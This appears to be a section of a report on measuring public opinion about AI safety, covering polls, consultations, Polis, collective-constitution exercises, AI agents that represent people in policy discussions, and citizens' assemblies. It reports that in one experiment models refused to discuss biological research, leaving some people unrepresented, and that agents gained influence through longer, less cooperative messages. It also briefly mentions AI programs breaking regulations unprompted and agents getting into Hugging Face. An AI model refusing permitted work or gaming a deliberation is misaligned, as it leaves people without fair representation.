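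Anthropic's staff know more about upcoming models, but they also chose to work for a company whose success depends on rapid progress, so a difference from their forecasts does not show that the public is wrong. The gap still matters because many people who told pollsters that AI was moving too fast were presumably not imagining anything like the pace its builders expect. If they came to share that expectation, they might want AI development slowed more, or they might decide that the benefits justify the speed.

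### Who pays for the poll

Campaign groups and AI companies commission many polls, and what respondents read just before they answer sometimes reflects the sponsor's interests. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), which campaigns for AI rules, polled 750 Republican voters from 8 to 10 May. According to ARI's *National Tracking Poll* (2026), the first question asked how concerned they were that foreign adversaries, terrorists, criminals or hostile governments could exploit advanced AI, and 83% were very or somewhat concerned. In the next question, ARI told them that President Trump was considering a plan for the government to test advanced systems for national security risks before their release, and 77% supported it. The opening question and the mention of Trump probably both raised support, since people who have just been thinking about terrorists are readier to favour testing, and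 many Republicans will favour a plan they associate with Trump.

The AI Policy Institute (AIPI, 2026) asked about similar testing in June and mentioned cyberattacks, bioweapons and nuclear attacks in its description of the tests. The Future of Life Institute surveyed 2,000 adults in the weeks before it published its *Statement on Superintelligence*. In that survey, *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), 64% said that superhuman AI should never be developed, or not until it was proven safe and controllable. That answer is very close to what the statement demanded, and people who had never thought about superhuman AI would find it hard to argue against waiting for proof of safety.

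Slanted wording does not create the whole majority for regulation, however. The consumer group Public Citizen (2026) circulated a poll in which 76% of voters preferred a candidate who supported regulating AI "because the risks it poses are so large". Nobody could choose that candidate without also accepting the reason. The University of Southern California also got 76% when it asked, without giving such a reason, how much the government was doing, though the questions differ too much for the exact match to mean anything.

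A sponsored poll's results are most believable when they are awkward for the sponsor. Anthropic (2026) surveyed nearly 52,000 Americans in November and December 2025 and found that only 15% trusted AI companies to decide how the technology is developed and used, a result the company had no reason to want. More than 70% wanted the government to have a role in regulation. Anthropic favours that too, so the credibility of this figure depends on the independent polls that agree with it.

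### Favouring a rule and caring about it

*Salience* is the importance people give to an issue compared with others. It can be low even when nearly everyone is on the same side. *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (Balara, 2026) reports that 77% of the 1,002 registered voters Fox News polled in May 2026 thought it extremely or very urgent for the federal government to address AI regulation. Every month Gallup asks Americans to name the country's most important problem in their own words. *Most Important Problem* reports that fewer than 0.5% named computers or technology that May. In September 1% did, while 13% named inflation and 30% named the government.

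The results are compatible because Fox News asked people how urgent AI was, whereas Gallup left them to raise the subject themselves. Gallup's figure may also slightly understate concern about AI, because someone who fears losing a job to a machine might just say "jobs".

Navigator Research, a polling project aligned with progressive causes, asks people to choose from a list the five issues that the president and Congress should focus on. In its *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published in October, 21% chose AI, compared with 61% for inflation and the cost of living and 44% for jobs and the economy. In the same poll, 66% wanted more regulation of AI and 12% wanted less. So at least two-thirds of those who wanted more regulation did not put AI among their top five issues.

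That is changing quickly. The share who chose AI rose from 7% in December 2025 to 11% in August and 16% in September. Support for more regulation rose by only six points between December and October. Most Americans had already decided which direction policy should take, and during 2026 more of them came to think it mattered. Until many more do, a legislator can oppose a popular AI rule with little political risk, which fits with how few midterm races AI seems to have decided.

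People can be concerned about AI without being concerned about frontier models. Job loss was the most common fear in Anthropic's large survey, named by 64%. Navigator Research found that 44% put safety and security among their top two worries, but that category combined scams and cyberattacks with dangerous weapons and AI threatening humanity. A politician cannot tell from the figure whether voters want protection from scams or from AI that threatens humanity.

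### Answers made up on the spot

Some people answer survey questions on subjects they had no opinion about beforehand. The political scientist Philip Converse described this problem in a 1964 essay, *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics*. Interviewers had put the same questions to the same Americans in 1956, 1958 and 1960. When asked whether the government should leave electric power and housing to private business, many people changed sides from one interview to the next, with no overall trend. Converse showed that the pattern was close to what would occur if a minority held firm views and everyone else answered by tossing a coin. These random answers became known as *non-attitudes*. The political scientist Christopher Achen objected in 1975 that vague questions caused much of the switching, and that people's opinions were steadier than their answers.

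Either explanation is a reason for caution about frontier AI, a subject that few people have studied and that questions often describe vaguely. The polls on the pace of AI development allow a rough check. Pew Research Center recorded 16% as "not sure", while 99% of AP-NORC's sample chose one of its three answers. Compared with Pew, AP-NORC had eight points more for "about right" and six more for "too slow", but only one more for "too fast". The surveys were seven months apart and used different methods, but the comparison suggests that people without an opinion mostly join the smaller groups when they have to choose, and that the majority for "too fast" does not depend on them. The 8% figure for "too slow" is much less reliable.

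Asking people how much they know does not solve the problem. Gallup's *SCSP American Priorities for AI* (2026), based on interviews with 3,152 adults in June, found that 68% considered themselves very or somewhat knowledgeable about AI, up from 60% a year earlier. Many of them may rate themselves this way only because they have started using a chatbot.

A better remedy is to give people information first. The Program for Public Consultation (2025), at the University of Maryland, wrote a questionnaire that describes problems with existing AI programs before asking about rules for them. Some programs, for example, had violated regulations without being told to. Respondents then at least know what the question is about. But the choice of examples can bias their answers, and unlike members of a citizens' assembly, they cannot question an expert or hear another person's objections.

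### Two ways of asking about a slowdown

Fox News asked registered voters about the speed of AI twice within about a month. In December 2025, they had to choose between developing AI carefully to manage potential risks and advancing rapidly to stay ahead of countries like China. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports that eight in ten chose the careful approach. In January 2026, Fox News asked whether the use of AI was moving too quickly, too slowly or at the right pace, and six in ten said too quickly.

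It is very unlikely that a fifth of American voters changed their minds over Christmas. The December question had no middle answer, so people content with the present pace had to take a side, and "careful" is an easy word to agree with. A person can also want developers to be careful without wanting them to slow down, yet the headline on the December poll was that voters wanted to "go slow".

Smaller differences between questions may matter too. In a YouGov poll of 9 to 11 May 2026, 71% of Americans said that AI was moving too fast. YouGov (2026) asked a similar question three weeks later and got 71% among Democrats, 66% among Republicans and 59% among independents, so the national figure must have been below 71%. Chance could explain some of that gap, but campaigners who quote only the higher figure are quoting selectively.

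### What holds up

The exact percentages are unreliable, but several findings recur in polls with different sponsors, methods and wording. Majorities in both parties think AI is moving too fast. This view predates the warnings of 2026. Public Citizen cites an August 2023 YouGov survey for the AI Policy Institute in which 72% preferred to slow down AI development.

The preference for more regulation has also lasted. *To AI or Not To AI?*, from RealClearPolling, describes a 2024 Pew survey in which 58% saw the problem as too little regulation and 21% as too much. In spring 2025, Gallup found that 80% wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that meant developing AI more slowly. The preference holds even when pollsters mention China, the usual argument against such rules. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) reports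 that in an April 2026 Change Research poll of 2,702 registered voters, a majority preferred stricter rules even if the United States might lose its lead. Most voters in an earlier survey by the same company wanted to keep that lead, so they did care about the competition.

Distrust is just as persistent, and it extends to the people who would write the rules. Gallup found that 27% of Americans had at least some trust in businesses to use AI responsibly. In the Fox News poll, 63% lacked faith in the federal government's ability to regulate AI properly, and Labow reports that 39% trusted neither party to handle it well. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) found that Democrats had become more doubtful than Republicans about the government's ability to regulate AI, although they are also the most in favor of regulation. With a Republican in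 the White House, people's confidence in "the government" probably depends partly on their view of the president.

When Navigator Research asked people to pick the three bodies they most trusted to regulate AI, 48% chose independent experts from outside the government and the industry, 33% chose a new federal agency, and 21% chose AI companies. Public support for regulation therefore does not show that people want the government to do the regulating.

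### How much safety, at what price

Byrne's committee complained that Britain had not decided how much risk from AI was acceptable, and none of these surveys can settle that question. Gallup asked about developing AI "more slowly" without specifying how much more slowly. Someone willing to accept the two or three months' wait that Amodei proposed would have given the same answer as someone willing to accept twenty years.

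Mentioning a drawback in a survey question can change the result a great deal. RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* describes a Politico poll in which 37% supported a new data centre in their area. Support fell to 23% if the centre would add $5 a month to their energy bill, and to 12% if it would add $50. Support for slowing frontier AI would presumably also fall if the question mentioned something people wanted and would have to wait for. Medical progress is the obvious example, since 48% of the Americans in Anthropic's survey ranked curing diseases such as cancer or Alzheimer's among their top three hopes for AI.

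Economists have a way to study such trade-offs. To find out what people would pay for safer roads, they vary the cost and the reduction in risk from one respondent to the next and compare the answers. A researcher asking about a delay in AI could describe what people would give up reasonably well, as a number of months without a new model. The reduction in risk is much harder to specify, because specialists disagree about both how dangerous frontier models are and how much safer a delay would make them.

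## Open consultations and online platforms

An open consultation lets people raise, in their own words, points that a pollster might not think to ask about, such as a loophole in a proposed rule for frontier models or a danger nobody has mentioned. On online platforms such as Polis, participants also vote on one another's comments. Unless the organisers recruit a sample, both methods attract only volunteers, as the open meetings of GM Nation? did.

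### Calls for comment

In *Lost in Translation*, Aaronson and Moreno (2025) compared how Australia, Colombia and the United States invited the public to comment on AI. They chose these countries partly because the governments published the responses, which let them work out who had answered.

| | Australia | Colombia | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Safe and responsible AI in general | A draft plan for ethical and sustainable use of AI | Open-weight models |
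| Open for comments | 1 June to 4 August 2023 | 29 January to 6 February 2024 | 20 February to 27 March 2024 |
| Background material | A discussion paper and related documents | A draft released two days earlier, with no link to it in the call | Definitions, legal background and 9 main questions with 52 sub-questions |
| Outreach | Government websites, an online town hall and 11 roundtables | The ministry's website and social media | Speeches at think tanks and an official notice |
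| Responses | 510 | 73 | 326 |
| Largest groups | Individuals (36% of published responses) and firms (24%) | Academics (58%) and the private sector (25%) | Individuals (74%) and firms (9%) |
| What came next | An interim response in January 2024 | The final plan, six days after the deadline | A report in July 2024 |

The American call was the closest to AI safety in the narrow sense, because it concerned open-weight releases, which are irreversible. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) ran it on President Biden's orders. Most people answered only a few of its many questions, and some seemed confused by them. On 21 March, six days before the deadline, Alan Davidson, the official in charge, said in a speech that the agency had "listened to concerns", but he didn't say what they were. The NTIA's final report mentioned the consultation without showing what difference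 the comments had made.

Colombia's ministry told Aaronson and Moreno that its staff had analysed the comments carefully and used the relevant ones. But the final plan kept the draft's structure and content, with no changes marked. The ministry had already consulted academics and industry leaders before it asked the public, so there may have been little left to change.

Australia did better, with a response that set out what people had said and what the government would do about it, including appointing a temporary group of experts to design safeguards. The government answered suggestions from the software company Salesforce and the Insurance Council of Australia, but also from an anonymous individual. Australians may also have been unusually ready to take part because, during the consultation, an official inquiry published its report on Robodebt, an automated scheme that had unlawfully demanded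 money back from people on welfare.

Aaronson and Moreno concluded that none of the three governments was truly responsive, because none really changed its policies. That conclusion is fair to the United States and Colombia but harsh on Australia. A temporary expert group is a modest result, but the Australian government explained publicly how the comments had led to it.

Turnout was low, at about one response for every 50,000 Australians, 700,000 Colombians or one million Americans. Numbers matter less here than in a vote, because one comment that exposes a flaw in a rule can be more useful than a thousand that repeat each other. The narrow range of respondents is a bigger problem. Colombia's respondents were mainly academics, and the American call attracted people who already had a stake in the dispute over open models. People who might be harmed by a cyberattack but do not follow government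 notices probably did not know that either call existed.

Aaronson and Moreno made eight recommendations:

- Teach people about AI and how to take part in consultations.
- Keep permanent portals for public comment and monitor them.
- Advertise calls for comment widely, using people the public trusts.
- Hold regular online town halls.
- Try newer methods, such as crowdsourcing and public challenges.
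- Make sure that underrepresented groups take part, including people without reliable internet access.
- Respond to what people say.
- Do more to give citizens an opportunity to comment.

Most of these would bring in more comments or a wider range of people. That would not have helped the Americans who wrote to the NTIA, because the agency did not account for the 326 responses it received. Aaronson and Moreno cite an OECD finding that only 32% of people in its member countries think a government would be likely to adopt opinions expressed in a consultation. More advertising will not persuade the rest unless governments also start explaining what they did with earlier comments.

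The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a November report from an organisation based in Beijing, tried to measure how well 24 countries do this sort of thing. One of its 22 indicators covers public participation. It has five criteria:

- The country has consulted the public on AI policy or law since 2024.
- Officials have summarised the comments or explained how they handled them.
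- The public can get official advice on AI risks.
- There is a national programme of AI education or training.
- People can report problems with AI through a complaints channel.

A country that meets all five criteria gets the top grade, S. An A requires a consultation and either the explanation or the complaints channel. Nearly 40% of the countries, which must mean nine, got an S or an A. More than half got one of those grades for taking part in international bodies and sharing methods of testing AI.

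The A grade is too easy to get. A government can earn it without telling people what became of their comments, as long as it gives them somewhere to complain. The criteria also don't cover how many people took part, who they were or whether anything changed. The NTIA's consultation would count in full because it took place in 2024.

### How Polis works

An official who receives several hundred comments in a consultation has to read them all and still cannot tell which opinions are common, because each person has written about something different. Polis, an open-source platform dating from 2012, deals with this by having participants vote on each other's statements. Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues (2021) explain the method in *Polis*.

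The organiser describes the subject and usually writes some opening statements. Participants see one short statement at a time and choose "agree", "disagree" or "pass". They can also add their own statements for others to vote on, but they cannot reply to anyone.

Polis records the votes in a *vote matrix*, a table with a row for each person and a column for each statement. An agreement counts as +1, a disagreement as −1 and a pass as 0. Hardly anyone votes on everything, so Polis fills each gap with the average vote on that statement. It leaves out people who voted on fewer than seven statements. It then uses principal component analysis, a standard technique, to turn the table into a flat map on which people who voted alike are close together. Finally, it tries dividing the people on the map into two, three, four and five clusters, and keeps the division whose clusters are most distinct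 as the *opinion groups*.

Polis looks for common ground between the groups by giving every statement a score for *group-aware consensus*. It first estimates how likely a member of each group is to agree:

(1 + agreements) ÷ (2 + votes)

It then multiplies all the groups' results together. The Computational Democracy Project's *Group Informed Consensus*, part of Polis's documentation, gives the same formula under a slightly different name. The extra 1 and 2 make the estimate one half when nobody in a group has voted and keep the first few votes from producing an extreme score.

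Suppose Polis has found two groups of 100 people, and everyone votes on two proposals. In one group 95 people agree with a ban on open-weight models, and in the other 30 do. A duty to report incidents has the support of 60 people in each group. The ban scores 96/102 × 31/102, or about 0.29, and the reporting duty scores 61/102 × 61/102, or about 0.36. The reporting duty therefore ranks higher, although 125 people agree with the ban and only 120 with the duty.

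The purpose is to stop a majority from outvoting everyone else. Every group has the same weight whatever its size, so a group of ten people who all reject a statement can push it far down the list even if a thousand others support it.

That protection depends on how the software groups people. If it had divided the same 200 people differently, the ban's supporters might have split 63 to 62. With the reporting duty still at 60 supporters in each group, the ban would score about 0.39 and outrank it, although nobody had changed a vote. The Computational Democracy Project acknowledges that the score can vary significantly with the choice of groups.

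The groups are rather unstable. Gelauff (2026), in *It Takes Three to Converse*, analysed 119 Polis conversations, each with at least 100 voters. Polis recalculates its groups as votes arrive, starting each time from the previous result, so the final grouping depends partly on the order of events. When Gelauff recalculated from the final votes alone, the number of groups was the same in 70 of 112 conversations, higher than Polis had reported in 33, and lower in nine. Neither count is necessarily right, but a minister told that the public falls into two camps should know that the same votes might have produced three. The method also always produces at least two groups, so it will divide people who largely agree.

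Missing votes make this worse. In conversations with a large and growing number of statements, the median participant voted on only 15% of those available. About 85% of that person's row is then filled with averages of other people's votes. Polis partly corrects for this by moving people with few votes further from the centre of the map, but it can't recover opinions they never gave. *Computational Challenges in Scaling Democratic Deliberation* (Grossi, 2026) adds that principal component analysis is not designed for agree-or-disagree data, and questions whether the clustering method suits the purpose.

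Organisers also have a good deal of influence. In Gelauff's sample, they typically wrote 23 statements before voting began, and across all the conversations they rejected nearly half of the statements participants submitted. The software also gives popular statements priority in what it shows next. Other things being equal, a statement with ten agreements gets 121 times the priority of one with ten disagreements. A bug turned this weighting off from March 2025 to July 2026, probably without organisers' knowledge. Gelauff advises organisers to reanalyse the full set of votes after a conversation closes.

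Small and colleagues describe Polis as a way to scale up deliberation, but Polis leaves out much of what deliberation involves. Participants read statements but not the arguments behind them, and nobody has to give them balanced information first. The median first visit lasts about four minutes, and fewer than one participant in ten returns. Polis is better suited to finding which questions divide people before a smaller group discusses them.

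vTaiwan, a platform that Taiwanese volunteers set up for debating national policy, used it this way for AI regulation in December 2024. According to *Bridging Voting and Deliberation with Algorithms* (2025), 104 people voted online, and the results helped to guide a workshop in Taipei three days later. The 44 people at the workshop had invited themselves, unlike the members of Taiwan's randomly selected assembly on AI. Polis sorted the online voters into five opinion groups, the most it can report. That leaves only about 20 people per group, so a handful of different votes could have changed which statements counted as consensus.

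### Rules for a chatbot

In 2023, Anthropic used Polis to ask the public how its chatbot should behave. The company trains its models partly on a "constitution", a written list of principles that its own staff had compiled until then. For *Collective Constitutional AI*, it worked with the Collective Intelligence Project, a San Francisco organisation that develops ways for the public to influence technology. Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023) describes a sample of about 1,000 American adults, roughly representative by age, gender, income and region. Participants were asked to "Help us pick rules for our AI Chatbot!" and could vote on existing rules or propose new ones.

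Recruiting a sample avoided the main weakness of an open call, but the organisers were still involved in the process. According to *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024), two people from the Collective Intelligence Project ran the public stage, then worked with two Anthropic employees to turn the results into principles for training. Anthropic's staff trained and tested the models. Huang and colleagues report that the public model showed less bias than the comparison model on nine social dimensions and did equally well on ordinary tasks.

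*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), a legal paper, treats that result as a step towards more democratic AI but objects that the process amounts to a kind of majority rule. Group-aware consensus can reduce this problem by giving lower scores to statements that one group rejects, but it cannot remove it, because a single model has to follow one set of rules and some people will have voted for others.

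The experiment had only a small direct effect on Anthropic's products. When the company released Claude 3 in March 2024, it wrote in the model's documentation that it had added one principle from the exercise, on respect for disability rights, to Claude's constitution.

OpenAI instead paid other people to design the methods. Its *Democratic inputs to AI* (2023) offered ten grants of $100,000 for experiments with "a democratic process for deciding what rules AI systems should follow". Nearly 1,000 teams and individuals applied. SiliconANGLE (2023) reported that the grants covered only model behaviour, although OpenAI accepted that democratic oversight might also help with matters such as AI's economic impact.

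OpenAI reported that the ten teams had trouble recruiting people across the digital divide and turning many opinions into one coherent set of rules. One team, Collective Dialogues, found that people trusted a process more if it combined AI with other steps, such as having experts select clauses or holding a final vote. Taking part also made people more likely to think the public capable of guiding how AI behaves. Rappler reported that 85% of the team's participants supported a clause requiring regular updates to a policy as AI's abilities changed. The clause is sensible, but it is also easy to support because nobody has to give anything up for it.

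In January 2024, OpenAI promised in *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024) to continue the work, and it began to design its own process for using outside opinions in training. In August 2025 it announced that it had surveyed more than 1,000 people around the world about its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave, and had changed parts of it as a result.

Rules for a chatbot have some bearing on safety. A rule against helping to make weapons, for instance, is a safeguard against misuse. People who took part in these exercises could influence what a model would say, but neither company asked the public whether to train a more powerful model, how much testing it would need or who could stop its release.

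The Collective Intelligence Project has since moved on to broader questions. In each round of its Global Dialogues, about 1,000 people from dozens of countries answer open questions about AI online and vote on each other's answers. Repeating the exercise can show how opinions change, and the open questions let people raise issues the organisers had not expected. The dialogues have mostly covered how people use AI, whom they trust and what they hope or fear. These topics are broader than rules for chatbots, but they are not closely tied to a particular safety decision. Most countries also have too few participants for the results to tell a government much about its own citizens.

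### AI agents in place of people

All these methods require people's time, and safety decisions often require technical knowledge too. *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, November 2026) tested whether an AI agent could take part on a person's behalf. Most of the team work at Google DeepMind. The agent interviews the person and then argues for that person's views in a written discussion with other agents. After each round, a separate AI system redrafts the group's policy. In principle, such agents could join far more discussions than a person has time for and use confidential information that companies and governments cannot readily show the public.

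The team began with simulated people, whose agents drew up rules for large groups of AI agents working together. In all 1,000 discussions, the agents agreed at the earliest possible point. Of the resulting policies, 916 required human approval for some kinds of action. Real people would probably not have agreed so easily, and the team wanted a task with lasting disagreement, so it had the agents divide a fixed budget among four priorities instead. On AI in biological research, for example, tight restrictions to prevent bioweapons competed for money with scientists' freedom to develop medicines.

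In the main experiment, 746 Americans, recruited to match the population on age, gender, race and political affiliation, each tried three ways of setting such a budget. They argued their own case in a discussion with four AI agents, sent an agent to speak for them, or gave their views to a single AI system that wrote the policy alone. They rated their satisfaction at 7.6 out of 10 for arguing their own case, 6.9 for sending an agent and 6.1 for the single system. There was no significant difference in fairness between arguing their own case and sending an agent.

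The paper's summary puts this more favourably, reporting that agents closed 68% of the gap in satisfaction between the single system and direct discussion. That figure matches a questionnaire participants filled in after each process. When participants compared the three processes directly, agents closed only a little over half of the gap.

More importantly, no participant talked to another person. Even in the "direct" discussion, the other four speakers were AI agents playing invented people, so the results cannot show that agents come close to a real public discussion. Participants split evenly when asked whether they would prefer a discussion with other people or an agent to represent them, but of the two, they had tried only the agent.

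The agents also gave some people more influence than others. In thousands of simulated discussions, an agent did better for its person if it wrote longer messages, cooperated less, stated its preferences in numbers or spoke later in the round. In a follow-up with Google's models, having an agent in the discussion brought the final budget about six percentage points closer to a person's wishes, and telling that agent to write 100 words per message instead of 5 brought it more than three points closer still. Anyone who knew such tricks would have an advantage over people who just said what they thought, and 80% of the human participants were moderately or extremely worried about this kind of manipulation.

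Agents' influence also varied by model. Those running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had more influence than those on four rival models, and those on Mistral Large had the least. Fifty-three of the 6,000 planned discussions failed because models refused to discuss biological research. Such a refusal makes sense for a chatbot, but from an agent representing someone, it would leave that person unrepresented on one of the most serious questions about misuse.

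Two of the experiment's six topics, biological research and cybersecurity, concerned severe misuse of AI. The others were deepfakes, the economy, education and privacy. None of the six was about loss of control or the pace of development, and no real money or policy depended on the results.

Using agents for decisions about frontier models is also difficult because people who distrust advanced AI have good reason not to let it speak for them, and the companies that supply the agents would have an interest in the outcome. In the experiment, people who had used AI more and thought better of it were more satisfied with all three processes, so a system of agents could represent enthusiasts best.

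Anthis and colleagues recommend using agents to amplify what people say rather than replace them. Aaronson and Moreno had made the more modest suggestion that chatbots could help people with the technical language of a consultation. For example, an AI system could have explained the NTIA's 52 sub-questions and left people to write their own answers.

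## Citizens' assemblies and deliberative polls on AI

In citizens' assemblies and deliberative polls, organisers choose participants by lottery, a method called *sortition*, and give them time to learn and argue before asking what they think. The lottery is meant to avoid a problem with open consultations, which attract mostly people who already care about frontier models, and the preparation is meant to help because many people answer ordinary opinion polls before they have thought about the subject.

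A citizens' assembly writes recommendations, while participants in a deliberative poll answer the same questionnaire before and after their discussions. The poll's main result is how their answers changed. The American political scientist James Fishkin developed deliberative polling and directs Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab, which has run several of these polls on AI.

### How an assembly works

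French-speaking Switzerland held a citizens' assembly on AI over two weekends in November 2025. The AI Center at EPFL, a technical university in Lausanne, organised it with the University of Geneva. Demoscan, a Swiss association specialising in sortition, designed the procedure. The EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) describes the four days in enough detail to serve as an example of each step.

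1. The organisers set the question. A narrow one gives decision-makers answers they can use, while a broad one lets participants choose what matters to them. EPFL asked about AI in general.
2. They invite people at random. The Swiss Federal Statistical Office supplied 7,000 addresses, and each person received a letter with a short survey about AI and a chance to volunteer for the assembly.
3. They hold a lottery among the volunteers, weighted so that the members resemble the population.
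4. Everyone gets the same briefing, which should be balanced. Marcel Salathé, a professor at the EPFL AI Center, explained the history of AI, how it works and what it takes to build.
5. Members question experts and politicians. The Swiss assembly met two members of the national parliament on the first day and heard more specialists on the second.
6. They talk in small groups, with facilitators who try to stop anyone from dominating. The Swiss members began by agreeing their own rules, such as sharing speaking time fairly.
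7. They draft their recommendations. By the end of the first weekend the Swiss groups had sorted their concerns into eight clusters. On the third day they cut these to five issues and set objectives for each, and on the fourth they wrote proposals.
8. They vote. The whole Swiss assembly debated the drafts, voted where it had to choose between them, and watched on a large screen as staff edited the wording.
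9. Whoever commissioned the assembly replies in public, accepting or rejecting each recommendation and giving reasons.

The last step depends on people outside the room, and it is the one most often missing from the assemblies on AI.

### A lottery for 40 seats

Suppose organisers have 40 seats and 400 volunteers. Graduates make up 30% of the population but 60% of the volunteers, or 240 people. If every volunteer had the same 10% chance of selection, the assembly would contain about 24 graduates.

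In a *stratified* lottery, the organisers first divide the seats to match the population. Graduates get 12 of the 40 seats and everyone else gets 28. The organisers then hold a separate draw for each group:

12 seats ÷ 240 graduates = a 5% chance each

28 seats ÷ 160 others = a 17.5% chance each

A volunteer without a degree is three and a half times as likely as a graduate volunteer to get a seat. The chances are deliberately unequal to cancel out graduates' greater willingness to volunteer.

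The 28 members without degrees are still volunteers. If half of the 160 followed AI news closely, compared with a tenth of all people without degrees, the draw would put about 14 close followers in those 28 seats, when a representative group would have about three. Organisers can correct only for traits that they ask about and have national figures for. They seldom ask about, or have figures for, curiosity, free weekends or confidence in speaking to strangers, all of which probably make people more likely to volunteer.

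The Swiss organisers wanted a balance of age, sex, education and political views, and of cantons as far as possible. There were fewer seats than the 72 possible combinations of four age groups, two sexes, three levels of education and three political camps, so the organisers calculated an individual chance of selection for each volunteer to come as close as possible to all the targets at once. They drew replacements the same way when people dropped out.

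Of the 7,000 people who got the letter, 734 answered the survey and 177 volunteered and could attend all four days. Among those who answered, 44% had been to university, compared with 49% of the volunteers and 37.5% of the 40 assembly members. People who placed themselves well to the right politically made up 11% of those who answered, 7% of the volunteers and 8% of the assembly, so the final draw only slightly offset the fall in their share. The organisers knew much less about the 6,266 people who did not answer. They suspected that the technical subject had put off some who felt they did not know enough about AI, and those people's views would be especially useful in a national conversation.

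Taiwan's 2024 deliberative poll on AI and online information shows how a sample can be skewed on a trait that organisers don't match for. According to *Utilizing AI to Enhance Information Integrity*, by Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs, the government sent 200,000 random text messages and received 1,760 valid replies, a rate below 1%. The organisers matched participants to the population by gender, age and place of residence, but not by education, and about 88% of participants had been to college or beyond. The organisers also aimed for about half of participants to need a computer or the internet at work, in line with the national workforce, but 93% did.

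### Why 40 people cannot serve as a poll

Even a perfect lottery would leave an assembly too small to measure opinion. In a random sample of *n* people of whom a share *p* agree with something, the usual margin of error is:

1.96 × √(*p* × (1 − *p*) ÷ *n*)

If 24 of 40 members vote for a proposal, 60% are in favour and the margin of error is about 15 points. Support in the population could plausibly be from 45% to 75%, so the proposal might not have majority support in the country. If 60% of the 734 respondents to the Swiss survey agreed with something, the margin of error would be about 3.5 points.

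Both margins are too small because the formula assumes a random sample of people who don't influence one another's answers. Nine in ten people did not answer the Swiss survey. The assembly's members spent four days trying to persuade one another, so one eloquent member could have changed several votes, and a second assembly with the same briefing might have voted differently.

A headline based on an assembly would therefore be misleading if it said "60% of citizens back a ban". Assemblies are more useful for showing which arguments people from different backgrounds can find convincing once they know more, and whether a proposal holds up against their objections. A government that also wants to know how many people agree could then put the assembly's proposals to a large survey.

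### What the Swiss assembly wanted

The 40 members made 20 proposals, some to politicians and some to society at large. They asked for a federal office for AI, an independent body to audit AI systems against ethical standards, and a task force against cybercrime that AI had made worse. They wanted a label certifying that a work was made by a human, stronger copyright, and more money for sports clubs, theatres and other places where people meet in person. They also proposed taxing AI providers that cause lasting job losses, but did not explain how to prove that AI was the cause.

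One of the assembly's proposals was lasting funding for AI research, with EPFL named among the institutions that should receive it. EPFL had organised the assembly, paid part of its costs and provided the main speaker. Members may well have reached the idea on their own, and in an exit survey they rated EPFL's neutrality at 9.8 out of 11. But they had only one main speaker, so they were not well placed to notice anything that speaker left out.

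In the preliminary survey, 63% of the 734 respondents were very or extremely concerned that AI systems might become too powerful or uncontrollable, slightly more than said the same about job losses. Respondents could choose up to two priorities for Swiss policy, and roughly 40% chose preventing uncontrolled or dangerous AI.

The assembly was free to take this up but mostly did not. In its opening message, it used the phrase "AI, good servant, bad master" and called for limits on AI systems' ability to make decisions on their own. But its proposals did not deal with testing frontier models, stopping a dangerous one or slowing development. One likely reason is that Switzerland can set up a federal office or fund a theatre but has little direct power over American and Chinese developers. The subjects of the briefing may also have influenced the proposals.

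### Nobody asked about pacing

The other main exercises had narrower questions.

| Exercise | When | Who took part | What organisers asked about |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's forum on chatbots | October 2023 | 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States | The principles that should guide how chatbots deal with users |
| Belgian citizens' panel | February to April 2024 | 60 people | A vision for AI in the European Union |
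| Taiwanese deliberative poll | March 2024 | 447 people | How large online platforms should use AI to deal with false information |
| Poll on Colorado's AI law | October 2025 | 202 people across the United States and 52 in Colorado | Algorithms that help to make decisions about work, healthcare and housing |
| Industry-wide forum on AI agents | November 2025 | 503 people in India and the United States | How agents should behave and what safeguards they need |
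| Edinburgh Data and AI Exchange | Spring 2026 | 99 people, mainly from organisations with a stake in AI | Skills, infrastructure, health data and oversight |

None of these events asked citizens how fast frontier AI should be developed, or how people could keep control of systems far more capable than today's. The Taiwanese poll came closest by asking whether the government should suspend AI systems that broke standards for accurate information. Participants in the forum on agents discussed human control on a small scale, such as whether an agent should get its user's approval before completing a payment.

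The sponsors' interests explain much of this. Meta wanted guidance on products it was building, and Taiwan's digital ministry had a problem with deepfakes. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* describes a poll about proposals in a state law that covers predictive algorithms but not generative AI.

Edinburgh's exercise was a "stakeholder assembly" designed by Oliver Escobar, a professor of democratic innovation. According to the University of Edinburgh's *Citizens' assembly key to giving public a voice on AI*, participants from government, the health service, finance, universities, civic groups and the wider public met for a single day. Unlike a citizens' assembly, it did not use a lottery to select a representative sample of the population. The resulting report, published in June 2026, called on the British government to set up a permanent citizens'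 assembly on AI and society. It also called for a legal test of public benefit before private companies could use Scottish health data, and for new commercial data centres to share their gains with nearby communities.

An assembly could help with frontier safety if it had the right task. *What an AI Citizens' Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide* (Xiyue, 2026) separates four jobs that people tend to lump together. Assemblies are well suited to saying what a society values and how much risk it will accept, and to judging afterwards whether institutions acted properly. They are badly suited to working out what went wrong in a technical incident, which takes specialists, speed and sometimes secret information. They also cannot choose the response to an emergency as it happens, but they can decide in advance what officials may do in one.

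This division fits the gaps that Byrne's committee found in Britain. An assembly could not have investigated how OpenAI's agents got into Hugging Face, but it could have considered how likely a disaster must be before a government stops a release. Specialists would still have to estimate the risks, and the briefing would need to show where they disagree rather than give only an average. In September 2026 the political theorist Hélène Landemore went further in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, proposing a worldwide assembly on the pace of AI development.

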